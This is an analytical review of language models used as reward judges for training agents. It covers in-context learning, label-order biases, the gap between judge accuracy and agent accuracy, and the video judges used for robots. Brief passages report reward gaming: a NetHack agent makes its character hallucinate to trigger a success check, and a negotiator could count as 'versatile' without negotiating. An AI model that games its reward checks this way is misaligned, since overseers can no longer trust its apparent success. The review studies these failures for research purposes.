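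### Teaching a rule or pointing to one

Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from the examples in its prompt. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) describes two views. In the first, in-context learning is a general learning procedure, similar to statistical inference or gradient updates, so a model can adopt any rule that the examples consistently follow. In the second, examples only sharpen distinctions the model could already make. If the second view is right, a user with unusual standards will struggle to convey them through examples.

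The second view gained support in 2022, when Min and colleagues found that replacing the labels in the examples with random ones barely reduced accuracy. Even with wrong labels, the examples show the model what the inputs look like and which answers are possible. But random labels follow no rule, so the result doesn't show what a model would do with labels that consistently follow an unfamiliar rule.

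Flipping every label is a better test. If the prompt labels favourable film reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive", a model that follows the examples should score close to 0 per cent against the true labels. Wei and colleagues ran this test in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). The accuracy of GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing, and only larger models could reverse their answers. Training models to follow instructions weakened this ability. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) partly restored it by training models on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels.

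Krishna Kumar repeated the test on eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight correct examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5 per cent of film-review sentences correctly. With eight flipped examples it scored 47.4 per cent, whereas fully reversing its answers would have given about 7.5 per cent. The flipped labels made the model much less accurate, but it did not consistently adopt them. The paper's headline result, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is not further evidence of this, because the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

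Models do much better when the labels have no prior meaning. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters examples in which, for instance, pleasant sentences carried the label "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar". They then traced how the models arrived at their answers:

1. Components in the middle layers store the class of each example sentence, such as pleasant or unpleasant, at the position of its label.
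2. Later components compare the class of the new sentence with the stored classes.
3. They copy the labels from the examples that match.

Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt reversed the models' preference. Replacing an example sentence with another from the same class had almost no effect, but replacing it with one from the other class had a large effect. So the models learned from the prompt which label belonged to which class, and could already tell pleasant sentences from unpleasant ones.

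Examples can also correct some of a model's strong expectations. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested vision-language models on pictures that contradict general knowledge. Without examples, the models often gave the correct count a probability near zero, and 16 examples raised it substantially. The models could already count, though, so the examples may have led them to rely on the picture rather than teaching them anything new.

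*In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) distinguishes three things examples might do: select a familiar task, combine familiar rules, or teach an unfamiliar rule. Choosing between known left-bin and right-bin routines only requires selection. Working out which size of object goes in which slot requires a new rule if training included no such mapping. The paper proposes this distinction as a way to design experiments, but it also helps sort the results above, most of which show models attaching labels to distinctions they already make.

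*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) tested the harder task of inferring a rule. Each input had seven or eight attributes with the values low, medium or high, and the hidden rule depended on only a few of those attributes. A rule might require the second attribute to be low and the fifth to be medium or high. The researchers gave the models 100 or 200 labelled examples and checked that only one rule fitted them, so a model's errors could not be due to a gap in the examples like the one in the ten-offer calculation.

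Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters labelled 67 to 83 per cent of new cases correctly, where guessing would give 50. When asked to state the rule, the models almost never got it right and typically listed nearly every attribute as relevant. Applying their stated rules to the same cases gave only 50 to 63 per cent accuracy, so the models' direct answers drew on something those rules left out.

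These results suggest that examples work well for showing a judge which side of a familiar distinction the user prefers. They are less reliable for conveying an unfamiliar combination of conditions, even when there are enough examples to determine it. Most of Kwon and colleagues' objectives were familiar distinctions, such as whether Alice earned more points than Bob. In their pilot study, they also flipped the labels to train agents in the opposite of a user's chosen style, and users rated those agents as much less aligned with that style.

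Most of the recent studies used models far smaller than today's strongest models, partly because tracing a model's internal workings requires access to its weights. Wei and colleagues found that larger models follow flipped labels better, so a current frontier model would probably be a more flexible judge than these results suggest. None of the studies used the models' answers as rewards.

### Order, balance and recency

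Two prompts with the same examples can produce different verdicts if the examples are in a different order. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) identified two causes in GPT-3. A model tends to give the label that appears most often in the prompt (majority-label bias) and the label nearest the end (recency bias). In a test with four examples, a prompt that ended with two negative reviews pushed the model towards "negative" even when the labels were balanced. Accuracy still varied widely between prompts when each had 16 examples.

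*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context* (2024) traces majority-label bias to attention, which weights each earlier position's contribution to the next word. The weights add up to one, so a label that occupies more positions tends to receive a larger total. When the researchers removed one example labeled "foo", attention to "foo" fell and attention to the other label, "bar", rose.

Models also contain attention heads (components that pass information between positions) that counteract recency bias. Gao and Gao found about two dozen that lower the score of the latest label. Disabling them left the model biased towards that label.

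The printed prompt for the stubborn negotiator has the labels "Yes", "No", "No", so both biases would favour "No". The judge's 0.97 accuracy on this objective suggests that the effect was small, probably because the explanations made most cases clear. The effect could be larger with a less explicit prompt. Since the order of the examples stays the same throughout training, any bias it causes affects every episode the judge evaluates.

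The most extreme imbalance is a prompt whose examples all have the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models eight examples labelled "cat" and then asked them to classify descriptions of dogs. Their accuracy was 12 per cent or less, compared with 51 to 86 per cent after balanced examples. One model, Qwen3-8B, scored 42 per cent when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and 0 per cent when all eight were. In a smaller Llama model, the middle layers still encoded the correct answer almost every time, but later layers overrode it.

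This seems to contradict Kwon and colleagues' result with all-"Yes" and all-"No" examples, but the conditions differed. Liu's models had at most 8 billion parameters and no instruction training, and the examples had no explanations. Putting the prompt in a chat format reduced the effect in one instruction-trained model but not in every model family. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) likewise finds less majority-label bias in larger and instruction-trained models. A user can avoid the problem by including at least one example of each label, as Kwon and colleagues did in their main experiments.

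Order effects are harder to remove. A designer can try all six orders of three examples on some labelled behaviours, but ten examples have more than 3.6 million orders. *Towards Human-Level Text Coding with LLMs* (2023) ran GPT-3 with 15 examples in three random orders and took the majority answer, which reduces the risk of relying on a bad order. In a training loop, this triples the number of calls, so the estimated cost of the million-episode run discussed earlier would rise from 16,000 to 48,000 dollars.

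*Order Matters* (2024) describes other approaches, including a method for scoring candidate orders and one that presents each example in a separate prompt. Shuffling the examples before each call would require no extra computation, but the same behaviour could then receive different rewards.

### When a description works better

A description is usually better than examples when the user can state the rule. In the Ultimatum Game, the phrase "less than 3 dollars" conveyed more than ten random offers could. Liu, Wan and Liu also found that models labelled new cases much more accurately when the prompt included the rule. Adding an example can even reduce accuracy. *Calibrate Before Use* reports that adding one example to a prompt for classifying encyclopedia entries lowered GPT-3's average accuracy from 36.0 to 25.9 per cent.

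Examples are more useful for aims that are hard to define, including those with misleading names. Kwon and colleagues defined a versatile negotiator as one who never makes the same proposal twice. Few people would guess that definition, and a judge given only the word "versatile" would probably reward other kinds of flexibility.

A user can also combine a description with examples. She could write "reject insultingly low offers", then label a few offers near the point where she becomes unsure. The description specifies the kind of rule to apply, and the examples help the judge find the threshold. Software can also draft and revise such descriptions from labelled episodes.

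However, a mistaken description can outweigh correct examples. Liu and colleagues gave models the relevant attributes and their required values, but added one wrong value for each attribute. The examples contradicted the wrong values, yet the models recovered the true rule less often in 11 of 12 comparisons. Mistral-Small-24B's success rate fell from 100 to 16 per cent on rules that required any one of several conditions. A user who supplies a description and examples should check that they agree, because the judge may follow the description where they conflict.

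## From correct verdicts to a well-trained agent

The accuracy of a judge's verdicts does not determine how well the agent it trains will perform, so Kwon and colleagues report two measures. Labelling accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that agree with the true reward on the behaviour that comes up during training. Agent accuracy is the share of the trained agent's behaviour that meets the true objective. Both measures require a true reward, so the researchers defined one precisely for each objective and used it only for evaluation.

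In the Ultimatum Game, the two measures almost coincided, at 0.91 and 0.90. They came apart in the other two tasks.

| Task | Source of the reward | Labelling accuracy | Agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | GPT-3, objective left out of the prompt | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Matrix games | GPT-3, objective named | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Matrix games | True reward | 1 by definition | 1.00 |
| Negotiation | Supervised network, three examples | 0.50 | 0.33 |
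| Negotiation | GPT-2, three examples | about 0.75 | about 0.31 |
| Negotiation | GPT-3, three examples | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Negotiation | True reward | 1 by definition | 0.84 |

The paper gives GPT-2's results only as differences from the other two judges, and the table converts them.

### One right outcome is enough

The matrix games were Battle of the Sexes, Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of a game's four outcomes gives the two players a pair of payoffs. Without seeing any examples, the judge listed the outcomes that met the objective named in the prompt:

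- Total welfare: the sum of the payoffs is as large as possible.
- Equality: both players get the same.
- Rawlsian fairness: the player who gets less gets as much as possible.
- Pareto-optimality: nobody can gain without the other losing.

The agent then learned to pick one of the four outcomes. It had no opponent and observed nothing, so it only had to find an outcome that earned a reward.

In the printed version of Chicken, the payoffs are (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (0, 0), and all but the last are Pareto-optimal. Kwon and colleagues score a list as 0 if it contains any wrong outcome, and otherwise as the share of the right outcomes it includes. Their published scores for random guessing fit this reading exactly. The next table gives the scores of some possible lists and shows what an agent trained on each would do, assuming it is equally likely to settle on any of the outcomes with the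 highest reward.

| Outcomes on the judge's list | Labelling accuracy | Chance that the agent picks a right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 0.33 | 1 |
| (2, 2), (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0.75 |

The second row explains most of the gap between 0.61 and 0.88. The agent needs only one right outcome, but the judge gets full marks only if it finds all of them. Labelling accuracy is the same in the last three rows, but the resulting agents are very different.

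The last row also gives reason for caution about the baseline, whose prompt asked only which options the players "should" select. Its labelling accuracy was 0.19, close to the 0.125 expected from random guessing, and the model often invented payoffs. Its agents were still right 54 per cent of the time, but with the usual payoffs for these games, an agent that picked outcomes at random would be right about 45 per cent of the time, because many outcomes satisfy at least one of the objectives. The baseline's agent accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its agents learned anything useful.

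When the objective was named, agents were always right on total welfare and equality. They were right 75 per cent of the time on Rawlsian fairness and Pareto-optimality, presumably because they failed in one game out of four. GPT-3 had defined Rawlsian fairness only partly correctly. It had defined Pareto-optimality correctly but made mistakes in applying the definition.

### Scrambled payoffs

Kwon and colleagues also shuffled the payoffs among the four outcomes. In Chicken, for instance, the pair (2, 2) moved from the first option to the second. None of the four objectives depends on which actions lead to which payoffs, so the question was as hard as before. A judge that worked only from the numbers would have done equally well on both versions.

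GPT-3 did worse on most of the objectives when the layout was scrambled. Naming the objective then raised labelling accuracy by only 36 points, compared with 48 for the usual layout. (The 0.61 and 0.19 in the table differ by 42 points, midway between the two, so they apparently pool both versions.) The researchers suspect that GPT-3's training data included these famous games, with each pair of actions matched to particular payoffs. The prompts didn't name the games, but the payoffs alone could identify them.

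Memorisation is a plausible explanation, but a model that tends to favour the first option would also lose accuracy when the best outcome moves elsewhere. The researchers had also tuned the wording of the prompt on Battle of the Sexes, which they then used as one of the four test games. Whatever the explanation, the scores with the usual layout probably overstate how well the same model would judge outcomes in a newly invented game or a user's custom environment.

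### Four negotiating styles

In DEALORNODEAL, where agents negotiate over books, hats and balls, the researchers defined four negotiating styles and gave the judge three examples with explanations for each. The table also shows how the agents trained by the judge behaved, using measures that do not depend on the judge's verdicts.

| Style | Definition | Alice's points minus Bob's | Alice's moves that were unique | Negotiations ending in a deal |
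|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | Never makes the same proposal twice | 0.17 | 99% | 98% |
| Push-over | Gets fewer points than Bob | −2.95 | 82% | 100% |
| Competitive | Gets more points than Bob | 2.92 | 74% | 88% |
| Stubborn | Repeats the same proposal | 1.36 | 52% | 82% |

The agents clearly learned to behave differently, in the directions the definitions require. Alice's accuracy averaged 0.80, compared with 0.33 when the supervised network supplied the reward.

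The comparison with the true reward is more informative because it separates the judge's mistakes from the difficulty of learning the task. Agents that received perfect verdicts still reached only 0.84, so the judge did not cause most of the shortfall from 1.00. The short training run of 250 negotiations or the limits of the algorithm may explain it. A better judge could have improved the agents' results by about 4 points on average.

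In some cases, agents trained on the judge's verdicts beat those trained on the true reward. Kwon and colleagues mention reward hacking and chance as possible reasons, and give the competitive style as an example. In that style, agents trained on the true reward broke off more negotiations, which left both players tied at zero with no winner. Chance seems the better explanation. Breaking off earns no reward under the true objective, so an agent can't be exploiting it. The judge's verdicts on this style were also almost perfect, so both sets of agents trained on nearly the same reward. With three random seeds per style, differences of a few points in either direction are unsurprising.

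### When "no" is usually the right answer

On the versatile style, the supervised network labelled about as accurately as GPT-3 but trained a much worse agent. About 70 per cent of the negotiations during training were not versatile, and the network output "no" 96 per cent of the time. Labelling every negotiation "no" would have been right about 70 per cent of the time, but Alice would have learned nothing because the reward would never have varied.

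The table compares four hypothetical judges on 100 negotiations, 30 of them versatile.

| The judge says "yes" to | Correct verdicts | Average reward, versatile | Average reward, not versatile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 versatile | 74 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 4 not versatile | 66 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 24 versatile and 24 not versatile | 70 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

REINFORCE, Alice's learning algorithm, responds to the difference between the last two columns. The judge in the bottom row makes 30 mistakes, as many as the one that always outputs "no", but it rewards versatile negotiations far more than others, so Alice would learn to be versatile. The supervised network accepts four negotiations per 100, so it must fall between the second and third rows. Its acceptances might push Alice slightly towards versatility or slightly away from it, and its labelling accuracy would differ by only 8 points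 between those two rows.

Labelling accuracy also depends on what the agent does. A judge that always answers "no" stays 70 per cent accurate only while Alice fails to learn. If she became versatile in 90 per cent of negotiations, the same judge would be right 10 per cent of the time. A high score during training can be a sign that the agent has not improved. Reporting separately how often the judge accepts good behaviour and how often it accepts bad behaviour would reveal the problem.

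### GPT-2 and the limits of labelling accuracy

The comparison with GPT-2 shows the largest gap between labelling accuracy and agent performance. GPT-2 judged negotiations 24 points more accurately than the supervised network, but the agents it trained were about 3 points worse. GPT-3 was another 15 points more accurate than GPT-2, and its agents were 49 points better than GPT-2's.

The paper does not explain this jump, and its averages over four styles do not show which verdicts GPT-2 got wrong. GPT-2 may have answered "no" too often, like the supervised network. It may also have answered "yes" to some easy but wrong behaviour that Alice then learned to repeat. Either error would make the reward useless despite a respectable labelling accuracy of about 0.75.

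*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found the same loose connection in language model training. It compared the accuracy of reward models on a fixed test set with the results of optimising language models against them. More accurate reward models generally gave better results, but reward models of similar accuracy could give quite different ones. The connection was weaker for reinforcement learning than for picking the best of several answers. That finding is likely to apply to agents like Alice, since training moves language models and agents alike away from the behaviour on which the reward's accuracy was measured.

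In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to answer medical and scientific questions, with a larger model as judge. When the judge gave scores from 0 to 10 instead of true-or-false verdicts, it agreed less often with reference labels in all four settings, but the models trained on its scores did better in seven of eight comparisons. Several of these gains were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

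The scores helped because they produced fewer ties. The training method compares several answers to the same question and learns nothing when their rewards are equal. Alice's algorithm also learns only from differences in reward, so fewer ties should help her too. The size of the effect may differ, because those judges assessed each answer against a list of weighted criteria rather than one yes-or-no question. Accuracy still mattered in that study. When the judge assessed all the criteria in a single call, it was less accurate in seven of eight settings, and the trained models did better in only six of 16 comparisons.

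Overall agreement also gives equal weight to crediting a failure and rejecting a success. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), a paper on judges of language-model agents, argues that the first error determines whether a judge is safe to use.

### The pilot study with users

The pilot study comes closest to the method's intended use, because nobody had written down a true reward. Ten people each chose a negotiating style, either one of the four above or one of their own, without knowing how the researchers defined the styles. Four picked accommodating styles such as "polite" or "considerate", four picked tougher ones such as "ambitious", and two picked "versatile".

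Each person read ten negotiations by an agent with no particular style and picked three: one that showed the chosen style, one that did not, and a third of either kind. They labelled each one "Yes" or "No" and added a short explanation. The researchers put these examples in the judge's prompt and used its verdicts to train an agent, then trained a second agent with the labels reversed. Each person then rated both agents on ten new negotiations, from 1 (least aligned with the style) to 5 (most aligned).

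The agents trained on the users' labels averaged 3.72, and those trained on the reversed labels averaged 1.56, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.001). This shows that the labels and explanations in the prompt changed the agents' behaviour in ways the users could recognise.

This comparison is weaker evidence of how much the method helps, because almost any agent looks polite next to one trained to be the opposite. The natural baseline would have been the agent with no particular style that produced the sample negotiations, but the users did not rate it. If it had averaged 3, for instance, the benefit of the judge would have been 0.72 points rather than 2.16. The trained agent's rating of 3.72 out of 5 also leaves room for improvement.

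### How much weight the results can bear

The paper's main claim is that agents trained with the judge are on average 35 per cent more accurate than the baseline. This figure averages gains of 23, 34 and 47 points in the three tasks, which used two kinds of baseline. In the matrix games, the baseline was the same language model without the objective. In the other two tasks, it was a small network trained on at most ten examples, and in the negotiation task its labels were no more accurate than chance. The small gap between the judge and the true reward in the negotiation task is stronger evidence for the method than beating such a weak network.

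Needing a true reward also limited what the researchers could test. The four negotiating styles, the splits of money and the matrix-game objectives are all simple enough to check with a few lines of code, and a designer who could write those lines would not need a judge. The experiments therefore show that the judge can reproduce rewards that are easy to define. The hope is that it does equally well on ones that are hard to define, but only the pilot study, which had ten users, tests this directly.

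The environments were also very small. The agents chose among four outcomes, responded to 50 saved offers or completed 250 negotiations, which made them unlikely to find unusual behaviour that the judge wrongly accepts. Longer training in a richer environment would give them many more chances to find it, so agent accuracy might fall even with the same judge.

The judge was a 2022 model. Current models are far more capable and would almost certainly make fewer mistakes in the matrix games. But agents trained on their verdicts might not improve by the same amount, as the comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-3 shows. Someone would have to train those agents to find out.

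### Later studies with agents that do not use language

A limited literature search in October 2026 found no study that repeats these experiments with a 2025 or 2026 model. Related work was also scarce early on. Of the 24 studies that Pternea and colleagues reviewed in 2024, only four, including the code-writing systems Text2Reward and Eureka, used a language model to design another agent's reward. More recent papers on reward design, such as Cardenoso and Caarls and *ROOT* (2026), cite the founding paper alongside systems that write reward code and others that judge images.

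In the closest extension, *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to drive on a simulated highway. The network received the car's speed and the time to a possible collision in each of three lanes, and chose among five actions such as speeding up or changing lanes. After each action, a language model scored it from 0 to 10, based on the speed and the time to collision in the current lane before and after the action. The prompt listed the goals of avoiding collisions and favouring speeds of about 30 metres per second when safe, but contained no examples. The score supplemented the simulator's own reward.

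The researchers tried three ways of combining the simulator's reward $R$ with the judge's score $s$, both between 0 and 1. They added the two, averaged them, or subtracted 0.5 from $s$, added the result to $R$ and rescaled the total. The table shows results on the standard highway after 50,000 training steps, with speed scores converted to metres per second.

| Reward | Judge | Drives without a collision | Average speed |
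|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | None | 89% | 26.8 |
| Sum | Gemma3-12B | 95% | 22.3 |
| Sum | Qwen3-14B | 91% | 23.2 |
| Average | Gemma3-12B | 99% | 22.6 |
| Average | Qwen3-14B | 57% | 27.8 |
| Centred | Gemma3-12B | 97% | 22.2 |
| Centred | Qwen3-14B | 80% | 27.0 |

The formulas only partly support Anvar and colleagues' conclusion that the way of combining the rewards matters and that the two judges have different attitudes to risk. The centred total, $R + s - 0.5$, ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 gives $(R + s)/2$, which is the average. The sum is twice as large. Doubling every reward does not change which policy is best, although it can affect how a network learns. So the difference between 57 and 80 per cent for Qwen must come from chance in training or from a detail the formulas leave out. This difference also gives an idea of how unreliable a single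 training run can be.

The result for Gemma is more consistent. The agents trained with its scores drove more slowly than those trained on the simulator's reward alone in all 18 combinations of road, training length and formula, although speed was a goal in the prompt. The simulator may exaggerate the benefit of driving slowly, because faster cars overtake a slow one and leave the road around it emptier. The researchers did not check the judges' scores against correct answers, so the study measures what the agents learned but not how accurate the scores were.

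*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) reports the labelling accuracy of newer language models. The models read pairs of paths through a small grid and chose the path that did better at reaching a goal square. Four Qwen2.5 models did poorly, mainly because they miscounted how often each path visited the goal. GPT-4.1, which could write and run a short program to count the visits, chose correctly for all 100 pairs. However, the prompt included the location of the goal, so the same program could have calculated the reward without a language model.

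Agent accuracy is only as reliable as the check that produces it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Klissarov and colleagues in NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game. They trained a reward model on a language model's judgments of what looks like progress, then trained an agent on that reward. In one task, the agent had to reach a character called the Oracle. It took a drug that made its character hallucinate, an image of the Oracle appeared beside it, and the environment's check recorded a success. The definition of versatility has a similar loophole. If Alice accepts Bob's opening offer, she has never repeated a proposal, so she counts as versatile without having negotiated.

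## What the judge is shown

The judge observes the agent only through a description that the parser $f$ produces, so anything the description omits cannot affect the reward. Designers therefore have to choose the description as carefully as the examples in the prompt.

### Two behaviours, one description

Write $\tau$ for an episode and $f(\tau)$ for its description. The rest of the prompt stays the same throughout training, so

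$$f(\tau_1) = f(\tau_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \hat{r}(\tau_1) = \hat{r}(\tau_2).$$

This holds for any judge at temperature 0, however capable. At higher temperatures the two rewards can differ, but only by chance.

Suppose an agent moves through a grid one square at a time. The start and the goal are four steps apart in the same row, and the square halfway between them is forbidden. The shortest route that avoids this square takes six steps. Whether the agent takes the direct route or the detour, the parser writes "The agent reached the goal", and the judge outputs "Yes". With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at the last step gives a return of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ for the direct route and $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ for the detour. Training therefore favours the forbidden route, even though the judge's output is correct for the sentence it was given.

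The description also limits labelling accuracy. If a share $q$ of the episodes with the same description meet the objective, a judge can label at most the larger of $q$ and $1-q$ of them correctly. Suppose 60 per cent of the early episodes that reach the goal avoid the forbidden square. A judge that answers "Yes" for all of them is right 60 per cent of the time at first, but its accuracy falls towards zero as the agent learns the direct route through that square.

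### Five kinds of description

The table shows how five kinds of description would present the direct route. The lengths are rough estimates.

| Description | What the judge receives | Length in tokens | Does it reveal the violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | "The agent is on the goal square." | 10 | No |
| Summary statistics | "Goal reached: yes. Steps: 4." | 10 | Only if the judge knows the map |
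| Event captions | "Entered the forbidden square. Reached the goal." | 10 | Yes, if the designer wrote that caption |
| Full action log | Every position and move | 50, growing with each step | Yes, if the judge follows the positions |
| Images or video | Pictures of the grid | Hundreds or thousands | Yes, if one of the pictures shows it |

The final state is enough when only the outcome matters, as in the matrix games, but it works less well for physical tasks. *WorldGym* (2025) tests robot policies in video generated by a model, and GPT-4o judges whether they succeed. GPT-4o was significantly less accurate in an early version that showed it only the first and last frames than when it saw the whole video. The later prompt includes an instruction to disregard the identity of objects where necessary, because the video has a low resolution, so a robot that puts the wrong object in the basket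 can still pass.

Summary statistics take little compute and stay the same length however long the episode is. The judges in the highway study described earlier received only such statistics, for example the car's speed. But statistics can miss how an agent moves. *ROOT* gives the example of a four-legged robot that is supposed to trot but pulls itself along with its front legs while dragging its hind legs, even though its forward speed looks fine. To fix this, *ROOT* has a video model criticise the robot's movements and a language model then rewrite the reward code. This raised the average rating for matching the user's request from 3.56 to 4.14 out of 5, although a video model also gave those ratings. Human evaluators preferred the resulting behaviour 51 to 63 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison.

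Event captions are sentences that a program writes when specific events occur. The Ultimatum Game prompts worked this way, briefly describing the offer and the response. Captions record only the events the designer anticipated. In the grid world, a designer who remembers to write a caption for the forbidden square could just as easily subtract a point for entering it. Captions are more useful when events are easy to detect but hard to value, such as the moves in a negotiation.

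If the judge sees a full log, the designer doesn't have to choose which events matter. The negotiation prompts listed every move, which was practical because the negotiations were short and each move could be described clearly in words.

### Long episodes and joint angles

Robot logs are much longer and harder to interpret. Suppose an arm records seven joint angles and the opening of its gripper 15 times per second. A 20-second episode produces 2,400 numbers, or about 9,600 tokens at four tokens per number, which is 12 times the length assumed earlier for a negotiation prompt. To work out the gripper's position, the judge would have to combine the angles with the lengths of the arm's segments, and the log would still not include the cup's position. Language models are unlikely to do this calculation reliably without a program, since the Qwen models mentioned earlier miscounted visits to a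 square even in short grid paths.

The parser could instead write "the gripper is 3 centimetres above the cup", but it would need the cup's position, which is available in a simulator but usually not in a real kitchen. If only distance matters, a formula would also use less compute than a judge.

Video avoids the need to measure every object, but long videos have to be shortened. *VLAW* (2026) reduces each robot episode to 16 frames, and *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives eight as a typical number. Eight evenly spaced frames from a 20-second video are almost three seconds apart, so a collision that is visible for half a second has about a one-in-six chance of appearing in any of them. For a benchmark with subtle failures, Memmel and colleagues kept every 60th frame and never fewer than eight.

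Another approach is to judge a long task in stages. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to divide a task into two stages. Their own reward model then determined when the robot could start the second stage. The robot's success rate rose from 20 to 70 per cent.

Video is also slow and expensive to judge. The method in *D&A* used 7,400 to 11,200 tokens and cost 1.5 to 6 cents per video, depending on which of four Gemini models it used. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, each video took 24 seconds and cost 3.5 cents. At that rate, judging a million episodes one at a time would take about nine months and cost $35,000.

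Smaller models on local hardware are much faster. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Reward Models* that an 8-billion-parameter model took 0.34 to 0.41 seconds to judge the current image. Comparing two images and explaining the difference took almost seven seconds. They requested a new reward every ten steps and reused it in between. Requesting one every five steps did not consistently improve the agents.

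### When a model writes the description

A vision-language model can judge a video directly, but the instruction may bias what the model reports. Memmel and colleagues showed GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to reward the robot for "unfolding the shirt". The model wrote a program that rewarded changes between successive frames, so any movement counted as progress.

They reduce this bias by dividing the work into three calls to a frozen model:

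1. The first call lists the objects in the scene, including ones that do not matter for the task.
2. The second describes each frame in terms of those objects, without seeing the instruction.
3. The third reads the descriptions and the instruction, defines what the finished task would look like, and scores each frame from 0 to 100 per cent.

The last call receives only text, so it cannot recover anything that the second call left out. An experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash measured this loss. The model scored videos of failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, and the researchers compared its ranking with the correct one using Kendall's $\tau_a$:

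$$\tau_a = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0.

| How the model judged the video | Without a definition of success | With a definition of success |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.486 | 0.561 |
| From a description without the object list | 0.343 | 0.457 |
| From a description with the object list | 0.546 | 0.626 |

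Hiding the instruction from the describer made the ranking worse unless the describer had the object list. Without the list, its descriptions left out relevant objects or didn't identify them clearly. For instance, if a shelf holds several books, the judge can't tell from "the robot moves a book" whether the robot moved the right one. With the list, hiding the instruction helped more than it hurt because the descriptions were unbiased.

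Some details, such as exact distances and spatial relationships, remain hard to put into words, which Memmel and colleagues name as a limitation. Numbers that appear in the picture are easier to describe. When a robot had to measure 16 grams of coffee and stopped at 14.8, the feedback included both figures and the judge scored the attempt at 92 per cent.

### How accurate visual judges are now

The main recent benchmarks use robot videos. The benchmark in *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot. The judge rates each episode from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), and the error is the average distance from a human-verified rating. A second benchmark, from Liang and colleagues, contains 976 videos filmed at three institutions and uses $\tau_a$ to measure how well the judge ranks attempts.

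The table compares general models with two that researchers fine-tuned to judge robots. It combines results from the three papers.

| Judge | Type | Rating error (lower is better) | Ranking, $\tau_a$ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, asked directly | Frozen | 0.69 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked directly | Frozen | – | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, asked directly | Frozen | 0.63 | – |
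| GPT-6 Astra, three-call method | Frozen | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| RoboReward 8B | Fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Robometer 4B | Fine-tuned | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Fine-tuned judges led both benchmarks when their papers appeared in early 2026, but the strongest frozen models have since overtaken them. Gemini 4 Argon ranked attempts better than GPT-6 Astra, at 0.73, though Memmel and colleagues suspect that Gemini's training data included the benchmark. The rating results suggest that prompting in three calls matters less for a strong model, since GPT-5.5 did just as well when asked directly.

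An average error of 0.63 on a five-point scale still leaves many wrong ratings. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.28 on one set of robot videos to 1.37 on another. Lee and colleagues created many of the failures in the rating benchmark artificially, by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with a different instruction, so the robot's movements are still competent. GPT-5 mini's error rose to 0.86 on the videos that included natural failures.

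*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three judges with human evaluators on natural attempts. One judge was GPT-5, and the other two were models trained to reward robots. The judges agreed with people on 72 to 77 per cent of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52 to 62 per cent for tasks with tools, where guessing would give 50. In a separate example, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. It knocked the lid into the bowl, but all three judges gave it high rewards. A current model might do better than GPT-5, but the example shows that judges can miss a violation even when the video includes it.

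Benchmarks that use only successful videos can hide such mistakes. They often measure how closely a judge's scores rise with time, so a judge that returned the frame number would get a perfect result. Asking a model directly scored 0.95 on this measure and the three-call method scored 0.89, although the three-call method was better at separating successes from failures.

### Whether better judging produces better agents

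Lee and colleagues trained simulated robots with judges of different accuracy and found a strong correlation (0.83) between a judge's accuracy and the robots' success. The judges were versions of the same model at different stages of training, so the correlation may be weaker across unrelated models.

They then trained a real robot on two tasks, with 20 test attempts for each result.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
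|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, frozen | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B, fine-tuned | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

The robot trained with the more accurate judge did better, but the judges are different models, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the same Qwen model with and without fine-tuning. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 55.6 per cent of attempts before training. After training with rewards for estimated progress, it succeeded in 54.4 per cent with the frozen judge and 58.9 per cent with the fine-tuned one, compared with 60.7 per cent with the simulator's own reward. When the judges only decided whether the task was complete, their accuracy was almost the same (69.2 and 69.4 per cent), and so were the robots' results. The researchers trained only one robot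 policy per condition, so chance could explain gaps of a few points.

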